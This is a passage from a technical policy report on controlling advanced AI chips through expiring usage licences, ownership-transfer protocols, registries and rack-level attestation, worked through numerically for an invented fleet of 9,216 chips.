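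A regulator has no sales to lose, and courts and legislators can hold it to account, but it may not have enough staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as so constrained that a crackdown on smuggling has been almost impossible. Such an agency could run an automatic renewal server but would struggle to investigate the cases the server flagged.

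Owners would also worry about policy changes, because a chip licence covers machines they have already paid for, whereas an export rule normally affects only future shipments. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the invented fleet had depended on American chip licences that day, the department could have used the same policy change to stop 9,216 installed chips.

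A regulator that signs every licence still has to trust the maker. In the firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of code that the maker signs, so the maker could release a version with a different key or no check. A single bribed employee might be able to do this. The security blocks avoid this problem because their key is built into the circuit, although the maker still controls the circuit's design.

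Neither a maker nor a national regulator would suit an agreement between rival states, because neither side would let the other decide whether its chips may run. An international body could sign the licences instead, but governments would first have to create it, fund it and agree on what it may know about their data centres. A deadlock among its members would also stop chips, because a chip halts whenever it receives no licence. Petrie also suggests requiring several signatures on each licence, which would let the members of an agreement keep separate keys.

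### How many signatures

Suppose three regulators each hold a key. The chip could require all three signatures, any two or just one. The table assumes that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen during the life of the chips, that each regulator's service is down 1% of the time, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can forge licences | Share of time when no licence is available | Who can block a licence |
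|---|---|---|---|
| The only key there is | 1% | 1% | Its holder |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% | All three together |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | Any two |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% | Any one |

Requiring two of three keys improves on a single key in both respects, which helps explain why Petrie mentions two thirds as a possible fraction. The real benefit would be smaller because the events aren't fully independent. If all three regulators bought the same model of signing computer, one flaw could expose all three keys.

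When three countries share control of permissions, the number of signatures required also determines which of them can switch off the others' chips. If all three must sign, each country can switch off the other two's chips. If one signature is enough, each country can license its own chips, and the agreement restrains none of them. If two signatures are required, any two countries can stop the third's chips, so when two of them are rivals, the remaining country decides every dispute between them. A country with many chips and few allies would be unwise to accept that last rule, even if the cryptography is secure.

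### Theft and loss of the keys

Someone who steals the issuer's key can forge licences that every chip relying on that key will accept. The issuer may not notice until it discovers that chips it refused to license are working. In the firmware design, the maker can replace the public key with an update, but smugglers would keep the old firmware and use forged licences for as long as their chips lasted.

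An issuer can limit the damage from a stolen key by using a different key for each batch of chips. If a maker sold a million chips in batches of 10,000, a thief with one key could unlock only 1% of them. But this helps only if the issuer stores the keys separately, because a thief could steal all 100 at once if they were kept together.

The issuer also has to avoid losing its keys, but keeping more backup copies makes theft more likely. Petrie recommends encrypting the backups, using hardware security modules and strictly controlling access to the buildings. If each licence needs signatures from two of three regulators, one regulator can lose its key without stopping any chips, and a thief who steals one key still can't sign a licence. However, issuing short licences requires the keys every minute of the day, so none of them can stay locked in a safe, and they are harder to protect than a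 maker's root key.

### Why withdrawal means refusing to renew

If the issuer learns that the holder of chip 0417 is a smuggler, an order for the chip to stop working might never reach it, because the holder can keep the chip offline and shielded.

When a chip needs a licence to run, its holder has to make sure the licence file reaches it. If the chip is offline, the holder must find another way to load the file, and if the issuer refuses to sign one, the holder has nothing to load. If the issuer instead publishes a list of cancelled chips, a smuggler would never load it unless the chip would not run without a copy less than a day old, which would amount to a one-day licence.

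The drawback is that a refused chip runs until its current licence ends. Let *L* be the length of a licence. If the issuer staggers the renewals, so that about the same number of licences end each day, the time left on a given chip is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*. A refused chip therefore runs for *L*/2 on average and for *L* at most. For a fleet of *N* chips, the total use after refusal is

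*N* × *L*/2.

With 30-day licences, the invented fleet could still run for about 3.3 million chip-hours (9,216 chips × 15 days × 24 hours) after the issuer refused to renew any of them. With 7-day licences, it could run for about 0.77 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take roughly 33 hours to do 3.3 million chip-hours of work. The four missing chips would get only 1,440 chip-hours even with 30-day licences, so licence length matters much less for petty theft than for the diversion of a whole fleet.

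Licence length also matters in an emergency. Petrie suggests that regulators could withhold all licences if a developer found very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system. Three days after such a decision, 57% of chips on 7-day licences and 90% of those on 30-day licences would still be running. Stopping a particular data centre the same day would require sending people to turn off the power.

### Licences in store

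These figures assume that the owner has no licences in reserve. If it has *k* unused licences for each chip, a refused chip can run for up to (*k* + 1)*L*. An owner could build up a reserve by collecting licences while its chips are switched off. After twelve weeks of collecting 7-day licences, each chip would have twelve and could run for 84 days after a refusal. For the invented fleet, that would be 18.6 million chip-hours, 24 times as many as with no reserve.

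To prevent stockpiling of licences, Petrie proposes making the chip prove that it has used its earlier licences before it gets more. If the chip has a secure clock, the issuer could also put a calendar expiry date on each licence.

### When the issuer's service fails

A chip can't distinguish a refusal from a breakdown, because no licence arrives in either case. If chips request a new licence only when the old one ends, a three-day failure at the issuer stops every chip whose licence ends in those three days. In the invented fleet, that would be 3/7 of the chips (43%, or about 3,950) if licences last 7 days, and 3/30 (10%, or about 920) if they last 30 days.

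A failure could disrupt a larger share of the fleet's work than the share of chips it stops. If individual chips renew at random times, a three-day failure with 7-day licences stops about 31 of the 72 chips in a typical rack, and a large job spread over many racks would fail almost immediately. It would be better for all the chips in a rack to renew together, because about 55 of the 128 racks would then stop and the other 73 would remain complete.

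Renewing licences early prevents most of the stoppages caused by a failure of the issuing service. If each chip gets its next licence *e* days before the current one ends, and the new allowance is added to what is left, every chip has at least *e* days left when a failure begins. A failure of *D* days then stops no chips if *D* is at most *e*, and otherwise stops a share (*D* − *e*)/*L* of them, where *L* is the licence length in days. The drawback is that a chip refused renewal runs *e* days longer.

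| Licence length | Renewal | Average run after refusal | Longest run after refusal | Invented fleet's use after refusal | Chips stopped by a three-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | At expiry | 3.5 days | 7 days | 0.77 million chip-hours | 43% |
| 7 days | 1 day early | 4.5 days | 8 days | 1.00 million | 29% |
| 7 days | 3 days early | 6.5 days | 10 days | 1.44 million | None |
| 30 days | At expiry | 15 days | 30 days | 3.32 million | 10% |
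| 30 days | 3 days early | 18 days | 33 days | 3.98 million | None |

A 7-day licence renewed three days early is better than a 30-day licence renewed at expiry, because it allows less than half as much use after a refusal and a three-day failure stops no chips. But no choice of licence length and renewal time avoids the trade-off completely. A chip that can survive any failure of *D* days must always hold at least *D* days of permission, so it also runs for at least *D* days after a refusal.

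Three days may be too short a reserve if someone causes the failure on purpose. A hostile state could halt another country's data centres without stealing a key, by keeping the issuer offline for long enough. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, plus emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. A stored licence can't be used after a security block restarts, because the block then generates a new nonce. If a data centre lost power while the issuer was offline, chips with these blocks would stop immediately, however early they had renewed.

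### Running out of fuses

Existing chips may not be able to use short licences. In the firmware design, the most secure record of used licences is a row of one-time fuses, with one bit for each licence. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. A chip with 100 spare bits that has to last five years can accept one licence every 18 days on average. With 7-day licences, it would run out of bits after 700 days and could never accept another licence.

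Restarts make this worse, because a chip that restarts loses the rest of its allowance and needs another licence, which uses another bit. A chip on 30-day licences needs about 61 bits in five years, which leaves 39 for restarts. A restart also postpones the next scheduled renewal, so restarts at random times use only about half a bit extra on average. The 39 bits would therefore cover about 78 restarts, or 16 a year. That should be enough for most chips, but one with a recurring fault could run out. On 18-day licences, almost no bits would be left for restarts.

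With 18-day licences, the hypothetical fleet could still run for about 2 million chip-hours after the issuer refused to renew them. The issuer could set a shorter limit without using any fuses by making chips request a licence with a fresh nonce, but then no chip could restart while the issuer was unavailable. New hardware could be designed to allow shorter licences. Petrie calculates that a security block with 2,000 fuse-like bits could support daily licences for five years.

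### Wrongful refusals and critical services

Some refusals will be mistakes. A clerk may enter the wrong serial number in a theft report, or a slow network may make a chip look too far away. The invented fleet would need about 480,000 renewals a year with 7-day licences, compared with 112,000 with 30-day licences. If the issuer wrongly refused one renewal in 100,000, about five chips a year would stop with 7-day licences and about one with 30-day licences. An error in the owner's own record, however, could stop all 9,216 chips.

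Owners need a fast way to appeal a refusal. If a decision takes ten days and the average chip has three and a half days left on its licence, an innocent owner loses six and a half days of use per chip on average. The issuer could grant temporary licences during the appeal, but a smuggler would then appeal every time. For the invented fleet, ten more days would give the smuggler 2.2 million chip-hours, nearly three times what 7-day licences leave after a refusal.

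A reasonable compromise is to give temporary licences only for chips that the owner can show to an inspector. An honest owner can let the inspector into the building and have the chips answer a challenge there, which someone whose chips are in another country can't do. This wouldn't help an owner whom the issuer suspects of misusing chips that are in the right place, so that owner would still need a quick hearing. The issuer should also have to give reasons for a refusal, so that the owner can correct any errors.

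Speed matters most where other people depend on the chips. A hospital might read scans with 16 chips in its own server room. If a renewal fails overnight, the chips stop, and patients may be left waiting for results. Slowing the chips would be less drastic, but in an emergency department, a reading that takes a hundred times as long may be no more useful than no result.

The issuer could give such users longer licences. If the hospital's licences lasted 90 days, its 16 chips could run for another 45 days on average after a refusal. That is about 17,000 chip-hours, roughly 2% of what the hypothetical fleet of 9,216 chips would have left on 7-day licences. Smugglers might pose as hospitals, but they would need 576 false ones to assemble a fleet of that size. Long licences for small users therefore seem to prevent the worst accidents while adding little risk of misuse. A hospital that rents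 its computing from a large operator is harder to protect. If the issuer refused to renew that operator's licences, it might have to keep a few of the operator's racks running for several weeks so that critical customers could move elsewhere.

### The dispute over kill switches

Chip makers' customers may reject built-in usage permissions altogether, whatever the appeal procedure. Around the end of July 2025, the Chinese government summoned NVIDIA's representatives to discuss alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that the US government had recently approved for export to China. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that American efforts to track chips were among the subjects. China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether tracking features could give the United States access to secure systems, according to TRT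 World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

NVIDIA denied that its products had back doors for remote access or control, and said that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", as Taipei Times (2025) reported. It also rejected American proposals to build in ways of tracking or disabling chips. It argued that hackers would exploit such mechanisms and that the world would lose trust in American technology, according to Today's General Counsel's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusation of Hidden Controls* (2025). Tom's Hardware linked the statement to the pressure from Beijing, so NVIDIA was partly trying to reassure Chinese customers.

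People who take NVIDIA's side of the argument usually cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and officials with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could forge the data that identified their chip's key, which let them encrypt calls that officials could not decrypt. Few people bought the devices, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

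Part of this history counts against chip licences. Splitting the key between two agencies didn't persuade the public to trust the government, so requiring a quorum of regulators might not persuade foreign buyers either. Blaze's discovery also suggests that people will look for ways around a mechanism meant to control them. But the Clipper chip gave officials access to private conversations, whereas a licence gives its issuer no access to the data on a chip.

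Proponents of licences reply that expiry requires no hidden access. The maker can publish the code, the owner can see every file that goes into the chip, and the chip never has to accept a command from outside. Petrie expects most owners to prefer occasional paperwork to a system that lets regulators monitor and control their chips remotely.

Licences that expire unless renewed limit the damage a hacker can do. Someone who steals a licensing key can use it only to let chips run. To stop chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block renewals until the licences ran out, and a reserve of several days gives the issuer time to respond. If chips instead obeyed an "off" message, a thief with the signing key could stop every connected chip in the world within minutes.

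The reply does much less for trust. A government that buys American chips is presumably afraid that Washington could switch them off in a crisis, and a licence from an American regulator would give Washington that power, with a few days' delay. It seems fair to call this a kill switch even if it isn't secret, and Petrie calls his own security blocks an off-switch. An international issuer would answer the objection better than any technical change. The Chinese market matters less to NVIDIA than it did, since the company said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard. But buyers in other countries could reach the same conclusion as Beijing.

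### Representative Foster's proposals

Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, wanted a licence check from the start. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he would soon introduce a bill directing regulators to write rules that would require tracking of chips after their sale and prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls.

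The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. As Infobae points out, it would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it.

Foster returned to the second idea in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which published *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling* on 12 November 2026. He said he would propose stricter legislation in the new year. The legislation would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Infobae adds that each processor would have to verify its own licence.

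How much a licence restricts a chip depends on what the chip needs it for. If a chip needed a licence only to join the internet, a smuggler could avoid the check by running a whole cluster offline. If it needed one to exchange data with other chips, an unlicensed chip could still work alone but would be useless for training a large model. Foster's 2025 idea of requiring a licence for the chip to start was stronger than either, because an unlicensed chip couldn't do anything. It would also need one of the mechanisms that engineers have designed but not yet built into a commercial AI chip.

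Foster told MIT Technology Review that the scandal over NVIDIA's links with Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for pressure to verify where chips are. NVIDIA has also moved towards verifying location, but none of the safeguards it announced on 30 November, as listed in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, would disable a chip. The private assurance that Foster says he received from the company also concerned tracking, so it doesn't show how quickly NVIDIA could build a licence check or how hard it would fight a law that required one.

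## Transferring identity records and permissions when a chip is resold

When the operator of the hypothetical fleet sells chip 0417, the chip's factory key and the maker's certificate should stay the same. The usage permission, the owner's certificates, the seller's data and the record of who is responsible for the chip all have to change. Someone has to make each change, and the seller, whose help matters most, has little reason to hurry once the buyer has paid.

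### The steps of a transfer

No single standard covers the whole sale, but the existing ones suggest a workable order:

1. **The seller proves control.** The buyer sends a nonce. The chip signs it with its factory identity, and the seller signs it with the key that the chip recognises as its owner's. If the seller can't do this, the buyer should suspect that someone else has a claim on the chip.
2. **The issuer checks the buyer.** It looks at the buyer's address, intended use and any export licence. If nobody does this before delivery, the buyer may own chips that it can't get licences for.
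3. **The issuer ends the seller's permission.** It stops renewing and marks the chip as in transfer. Otherwise the seller could keep collecting licences and forward them to the buyer.
4. **The seller removes its data and certificates.** If it doesn't revoke its certificates as well, its own verifiers may still accept the chip as part of its fleet.
5. **The seller releases the chip to the buyer.** Without a release, a chip with an ownership lock rejects the buyer's settings.
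6. **The buyer installs its own keys and certificates.** Until it does, the chip still treats the seller as its owner.
7. **The buyer registers the chip.** The chip answers a timed challenge from its new site, the registry records the new owner, and the issuer signs the first new licence. If the buyer skips this step, the record still names the seller.

Step 3 has a loophole. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip powered down for shipping arrives with an empty meter. But a licence file names the chip and not its owner, so any licence the seller hasn't used will also work for the buyer. The buyer's first new licence has a higher ID, which makes the older ones useless, but a buyer who wanted to avoid registering could use up the old ones first. The issuer could prevent this by requiring Petrie's proof of used licences just before the sale.

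### Vouchers that each seller signs

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards, has a specification for handing a device to a new owner. The group designed it for connected devices such as sensors, but its *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026) presents it as suitable for any device that has to join an owner's management system.

The main document is the ownership voucher, a chain of signed public keys that begins with the maker's, *pk*₀. The maker signs the first owner's key, *pk*₁, the first owner signs the second owner's key, *pk*₂, and so on. The device stores only a fingerprint of *pk*₀. When it starts up at its final destination, it checks that the first key in the voucher matches the fingerprint, that each key has signed the next, and that the new owner holds the private key that matches the last public key in the voucher.

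A seller can extend a device's voucher without unpacking the device, so a chip could pass through three brokers in a sealed box, with each broker adding a signature. After the last buyer connects the device, it replaces all its ownership credentials but keeps its attestation key, which preserves its factory identity. It also sends the buyer the data needed to start a new voucher for the next resale. If the process fails halfway, the device keeps its old credentials and tries again.

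A voucher doesn't prevent a double sale. A dishonest seller can sign the same chip over to two buyers, and both vouchers will pass every check. The first buyer to connect the chip gets control, and the other buyer's voucher then fails because the fingerprint in the chip has changed. A voucher also contains keys but no names. The FIDO Alliance notes that the owner in its protocol may not be the legal owner.

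Some devices support only a few transfers, because each transfer may use up some of their write-once memory. An owner can permanently disable the protocol, after which someone has to set up new credentials by other means. A device may offer a factory reset that cancels all outstanding vouchers, but the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2022) doesn't require makers to support it.

### A maker that approves each new owner

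The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, gave the maker a larger role. Under the IETF standard *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, RFC 8995, a network device in its factory state joins a new owner's network after the maker's signing service approves. The owner's server forwards a signed request containing the device's serial number. The service replies with its own kind of voucher, which names the new owner's key, and the device checks the voucher's signature with a key built into its firmware. The service also logs the networks for which it has issued vouchers.

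The maker can therefore see when a device has changed hands, and refuse. IETF describes several ways it could use this power:

- If the owner has reported a theft, the maker can refuse the new holder, who reveals a network address and an identity by asking.
- For an ordinary sale, the maker can wait for the seller to confirm, or allow every resale that nobody has objected to.
- It can decide that it doesn't recognise the sale, and treat the buyer like a thief.
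- It can refuse because it no longer supports the product or because the owner hasn't paid an annual fee.

A maker that offers theft protection has to investigate theft reports, because a false one could harm a legitimate owner. The owner might not discover the harm for years, until a technician replaces a main board component and the reset device needs a new voucher.

The IETF argues that vouchers are a poor way to enforce licence terms because devices enrol so rarely. Infrequent enrolment wouldn't protect AI chips whose licences had to be renewed weekly. If the same company controlled transfers and renewals, a false report could stop a working chip within days. An IETF draft on delegating vouchers lists the need for the maker's approval as a drawback for distributors, who can't transfer ownership as they see fit.

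### A lock inside the chip

OpenTitan's open design keeps the owner's public keys on the chip and lets the chip enforce them. OpenTitan describes a transfer that needs neither help nor permission from the maker:

1. The seller signs an unlock command that contains the chip's ID and its current nonce. The chip restarts in an unlocked state.
2. The seller delivers the chip.
3. The buyer writes its own keys and settings into a reserved page of memory and loads firmware signed with one of those keys.
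4. If the new firmware fails to start, the buyer can try again. If it starts, the buyer signs an activation command and the chip locks itself to its new owner.

The seller can unlock the chip for anyone or for one named buyer. Naming the buyer is safer during shipping, because a thief who intercepts a chip unlocked for anyone can claim it with their own keys.

An owner can also choose settings that prevent the unlock key from releasing the chip to anyone else. This limits the damage if that key leaks, but the owner must then sign new settings with its main owner key before it can sell the chip. OpenTitan suggests that an owner might keep the main key offline and require several people to act together to use it. According to the draft, activation erases the previous owner's firmware area, but the setting that controls this is marked as unimplemented. A careful seller would erase everything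 before shipping, including the server's drives, which probably hold most of the seller's data.

Buyers may inherit restrictions too. An older OpenTitan specification lets the maker or a previous owner limit where certain keys can be used, and according to OpenTitan, a later transfer can't remove those limits.

OpenTitan is a security chip, whereas Caliptra is designed to be built into larger processors. NVIDIA engineers wrote the specification for the Open Compute Project's proposed method of transferring ownership, which includes an example for Caliptra. Under this method, the device checks firmware for the owner's signature after checking for the maker's. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* promotes the method as a way to resell equipment without involving the vendor or programming fuses by hand, so that fewer working machines become waste. NVIDIA's involvement doesn't mean that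 its accelerators support the method.

| | FIDO voucher | Maker's service (RFC 8995) | OpenTitan lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose signature moves the device? | The current owner's | The maker's or its agent's | The current owner's |
| Can brokers trade it in a sealed box? | Yes, each one signs the voucher | Yes, if the maker accepts the last buyer | Only if the seller unlocked it for anyone |
| What if the seller disappears? | The buyer needs a reset outside the protocol | The maker can still approve | The chip stays locked unless someone has an override |
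| What if the maker disappears? | Transfers continue | Someone else has to run the service | Transfers continue, but some faults need the supplier |

### Ending the seller's local identity

A new owner's keys control what the chip accepts, but they don't necessarily change the key it signs with. In Caliptra, the buyer can change this local signing key by programming new random bits. The chip can't go back to the old key, so the seller's certificate for that key no longer matches the chip.

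If the buyer leaves the bits unchanged and the seller forgets to revoke the chip's certificate, chip 0417 could still pass as one of the seller's. It could answer a challenge from the seller's verifier and perhaps receive work or data meant for the seller's own machines. Setting new bits prevents this even if the certificate is never revoked. The seller couldn't impersonate the chip in either case, because it never had the factory secret.

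But if an owner programs all 32 bytes of the reserved fuses, the next owner has none left to program. If the maker allowed owners to program half at a time, the first and second owners could each add 128 random bits, which is still too many to guess. A third owner would have to keep the second owner's local identity or find another way to change it.

A chip could derive its identity from a key that each owner installs. The Open Compute Project includes such a key among the inputs that a device can report. The key is kept in ordinary memory, so an owner can replace it as often as necessary. But reinstalling the seller's key would reactivate any certificate that the seller had failed to revoke. Burned fuses prevent this because they cannot be reset, so splitting the fuses seems the better choice for a chip that will probably change hands only once or twice.

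### What a registry would add

None of the three transfer methods provides the record of owners that a licensing scheme would need. A FIDO voucher has no names, the maker's log under RFC 8995 may contain only pseudonyms, and an OpenTitan chip stores its current owner's key but has no public list of past sales.

A useful registry could be small. For each chip, it would need to record the serial number, factory public key, legal owner, owner's current public key, site and a status such as "in use", "in transfer", "stolen" or "scrapped". It could also record a lender's claim on the chip. If buyers refused to pay until the registry had marked a chip as in transfer to them, a seller couldn't sell it twice, because the second buyer would see the first buyer's entry.

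The registry should keep a resold chip in the seller's name until the buyer has confirmed the purchase and the chip has responded from the buyer's site. If the seller's word were enough, a smuggler could keep a chip, report selling it to a company that didn't exist, and no longer be responsible for it. This requirement also gives the seller a reason to choose buyers who will register.

A full registry would show competitors or hostile states where the world's AI chips are. To avoid this, the public could query one serial number at a time and learn only whether the chip is free to sell. Only the issuer and authorised investigators would see names and sites.

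### Insolvency, loans and disputed ownership

If the operator goes bankrupt, a court may give a liquidator the right to sell its chips, but that right doesn't include the private key needed to release them. If using the key requires three employees and two have left, it may be impossible to release 9,216 working chips.

A lender that accepts chips as collateral has the same problem if the borrower defaults. With OpenTitan's design, the lender could ask the borrower to sign an unlock command for each chip in advance, naming the lender as the next owner, and store the commands until it needed them. Each command stays valid until the chip's nonce changes, which happens only after a successful ownership command.

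But the borrower could quietly cancel this protection. If it unlocked a chip to update its own settings, the nonce would change and the lender's file would stop working. The lender would have to check the nonces regularly and ask for a new file whenever one changed. With FIDO vouchers, the borrower could sign the voucher over to the lender in advance, but the borrower could void that copy by connecting the chip to its own systems again. It would be safer to give an independent trustee one of the keys needed for any change of ownership.

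Under Secure Device Onboard's *resale protocol*, a forerunner of FIDO's, an owner can deliberately make a device impossible to transfer by destroying the credentials so that nobody, including the owner, can recover them. That may suit a cheap sensor, but a lender should forbid it in any loan secured on accelerators.

When ownership of a chip is disputed, two companies may each have a contract for it, though only one has the key. Cryptography can show who was able to sign a transfer, but not whether a director had authority to sell or whether the buyer paid. The registry should block further sales until a court decides, but let the chip keep running unless there is evidence of theft or diversion. If a claim alone could stop chips from running, a competitor could shut down a data centre by filing one.

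### Brokers, abandoned products and borders

A broker may offer chips that it never registered. Before paying, the buyer can challenge each chip, look up its serial number and ask the registered owner to confirm the sale, which would expose replicas and stolen chips. If the broker refused to power on even a sample, the buyer would have good reason to decline the sale.

A maker that ends support can strand chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. The IETF requires makers to offer at least one way to enrol a device without any of the maker's servers. It also recommends that makers deposit their signing keys with a third party, as software companies have long done with source code, so that another company could take over the service. If the maker let a seller replace the key that the device trusts, the seller could run the service for its buyer. Similar duties for AI chips would have to cover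 more than transfers, because a second-hand buyer would also need someone to sign firmware updates and report whether a certificate had been revoked.

Exporting a used chip is harder, because the old permission may be invalid at the destination and the new country may have a different issuer. With Petrie's firmware design, the chip maker would have to supply firmware containing the new issuer's key. A chip with his security blocks could never switch to a different issuer, because nobody can replace the key in its circuits. Countries that expected to trade used chips would need a common issuer, or chips that accepted several issuers from the start.

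The address of the buyer's server is a poor guide to which country's rules apply. IETF notes that the maker sees the address of the server that requests the voucher, which is probably at the company's headquarters, but not the address of the device. The maker might therefore mistake a multinational company for a grey-market dealer, one that buys equipment in one market and uses it in another. The opposite mistake is more serious for export control, since a company with a server in Singapore could enrol a chip that is in a prohibited country. A timed challenge to the chip would be much better evidence of its location.

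### Who may override a missing release

Phones are the most familiar precedent. Since 2013, Apple's Activation Lock has tied an iPhone to its owner's account, so a thief who erases the phone still can't set it up. Police in several cities reported fewer iPhone thefts in the following years, although other causes may have contributed. But recyclers also receive working phones whose owners forgot to turn off the lock, and often have to break them up for parts.

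The comparison with phones holds fairly well for theft. A stolen accelerator that a thief can't license or resell is worth much less, and a buyer can check for a lock before paying. The comparison is weaker for accidental scrapping. A company selling a rack of accelerators has a contract and an expensive product, so it's far more likely than a private phone owner to complete the paperwork. But losing an owner key could make thousands of chips unusable, whereas losing a phone password affects one phone.

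An ownership lock like the ones on phones does little against chip smuggling unless an issuer also checks the next owner. A phone thief doesn't have the owner's cooperation, but in the smuggling schemes that prosecutors and researchers describe, the registered buyer is often part of the plot and would willingly sign a release.

The remaining decision is who may move a chip when the seller doesn't sign:

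| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seller can release | Nobody else can take the chip | A lost key strands it permanently |
| The maker may override | A quick remedy for lost keys and bankruptcies | The maker may prefer to sell new chips, or believe a false claim |
| A court or regulator may order an override | Both sides can present evidence | It is slow, and foreign owners may not trust it |

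In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the current owner or the company that created the chip can endorse a new owner's keys. This maker's override would let a new owner take over a bankrupt operator's chips, but anyone who stole the maker's endorsement key could try to claim other people's chips.

The best default is probably to require the seller's release and to allow an override only if a court orders it and the maker signs it, so that neither the court nor the maker could transfer a chip alone. The maker should also have to notify the registered owner and wait, perhaps for 30 days, so that the owner can object. If 1,152 chips sat idle for that long, an honest buyer would lose about 829,000 chip-hours. That is a large loss, but an owner who lost the same chips to a forged claim would lose much more. A government that feared American control of its data centres would still want its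 own courts to have a say, as well as American ones.

### The invented fleet sells 16 racks

Suppose the operator in Malaysia now sells 1,152 chips, one eighth of its fleet. A university buys ten racks (720 chips) and a broker buys six (432 chips). The operator keeps 8,064 chips in 112 racks.

Before the sale, all 1,152 chips answer a challenge. The issuer approves both buyers and stops renewing the operator's licences for these chips. The registry marks them as in transfer and records each buyer's public key. If the operator skipped this process, its next audit would find 12.5% of the fleet missing.

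When the university buys the ten racks, its technicians install them, load the new keys and confirm that every chip responds from the campus. The registry replaces the operator's name with the university's, and the issuer signs 720 licences. The maker's certificates don't change, so the chips' repair histories still match them.

The broker never unpacks its six racks. Five days after buying them, it sells them to a start-up without registering. What happens next depends on how the operator released them:

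- **With FIDO vouchers**, the broker can sign the chips over to the start-up in their boxes. The start-up gains control, but the registry still lists the chips as on their way to the broker.
- **If the operator unlocked them for the broker only**, they reject the start-up's keys. The broker has to power them on, take ownership and release them again.
- **If the operator unlocked them for anyone**, the start-up can take control, and so could a thief. Nothing in the chips shows that the broker was ever involved.

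Suppose the operator used vouchers. When the start-up applies for licences, the issuer refuses because it hasn't approved the new owner. But the voucher contains the broker's signature, and the registry already has the broker's public key, so the issuer can confirm that the broker agreed to the sale, even if the broker has since closed. It then has to check only the start-up and the chips' location. If those checks take two weeks, the start-up loses about 145,000 chip-hours and may want compensation from the broker.

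The refusal works only if the start-up has no other licences. If the operator had passed on one unused 7-day licence with each chip, the six racks could run for about 73,000 chip-hours before anyone had to apply for another. If the chips didn't check for licences, and today's chips don't, the start-up could use them indefinitely. The issuer could question the operator and the broker, but it would have no technical way to make the start-up come forward.

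## Keeping identity and permission in order when chips are moved or replaced

Most chips leave a rack because they failed and were replaced or because operators need them elsewhere, not because they were sold. Each chip keeps its own identity throughout, but a permission may cover a whole rack or cluster. A cluster has no key of its own, since it is just the set of accelerators, processors, switches and network cards connected at the moment.

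Suppose the operator of the invented fleet replaces 5% of its accelerators a year. Before the sale of the 16 racks, when the fleet has all 9,216 chips, that means 461 replacements a year, or about one every 19 hours. Each rack has a chip replaced 3.6 times a year on average, and a list of the whole fleet is usually out of date within a day.

### How many identities a rack contains

According to NVIDIA, its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 accelerators with 36 ordinary processors. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab* reports that they sit in 18 removable compute trays, and that another nine trays hold the switches that connect them. Each compute tray therefore has four accelerators and two processors. NVIDIA also puts four network boards in each compute tray and four switch chips in each switch tray, which brings the rack to 216 parts.

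Some of these parts have several identities. NVIDIA's documentation for one of its switch trays lists separate attestations for the management controller, a programmable chip, the processor's start-up firmware, the switch firmware and a small security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). NVIDIA certifies the key that signs the TPM's attestations, while the company that makes the TPM certifies a second key that can only decrypt. A verifier can encrypt a random number with the public half of this second key, and only the right TPM can recover it.

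If the invented fleet's racks have the same layout, a technician who replaces one accelerator has to pull out a tray that holds three others. Two accelerators and a processor share a circuit board in that layout, so a repair may change three identities at once. If technicians replaced the whole tray every time, 461 faults a year would change 1,844 accelerator identities.

### A signed list of members

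The simplest group identity is a list. The issuer collects the members' public keys, *pk*₁ to *pk*ₙ, adds a version number *v*, and signs everything together:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, (*v*, *pk*₁, …, *pk*ₙ)).

A verifier checks this signature, then sends each member a nonce and records which ones answer. After a replacement, the issuer signs version *v* + 1 of the list, in which one key has changed. The verifier has to reject older versions, or the operator could keep presenting a list that includes a chip it has taken away.

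A standard format for such lists already exists. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026) defines a platform certificate that lists the parts of one machine, with details such as each part's maker, model and serial number. After the machine leaves the factory, system integrators and resellers record changes to it in "delta" certificates. A rack in the invented fleet would need about 18 delta certificates in five years for its accelerators alone. A verifier that missed one would have the wrong list, so it would be safer to issue a complete new certificate from time to time.

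A platform certificate is only as reliable as the integrator who signs it, who can copy a serial number from a label without checking the part itself. If the certificate also lists each part's public key, a verifier can test every entry independently.

### Attesting the members together

A verifier can also ask for evidence from several parts at once. Intel (2026) offers this for servers that combine its processors with NVIDIA's H100 or B200 GPUs. Intel checks the processor's evidence, normally forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA, and returns one signed result that covers both. If NVIDIA's service doesn't respond, the customer gets an error instead of a result. One request can cover at most eight GPUs, so a rack of 72 GPUs would need nine requests and the invented fleet would need 1,152.

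Intel's result gives a single pass or fail for all the GPUs, plus details for each one. If one check in a thousand fails by mistake, the chance that a group of *n* chips fails by mistake is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.8% for eight chips, 7% for a rack and 99.99% for the hypothetical fleet. A single pass or fail for a whole cluster would therefore be useless without details showing the verifier which chips failed.

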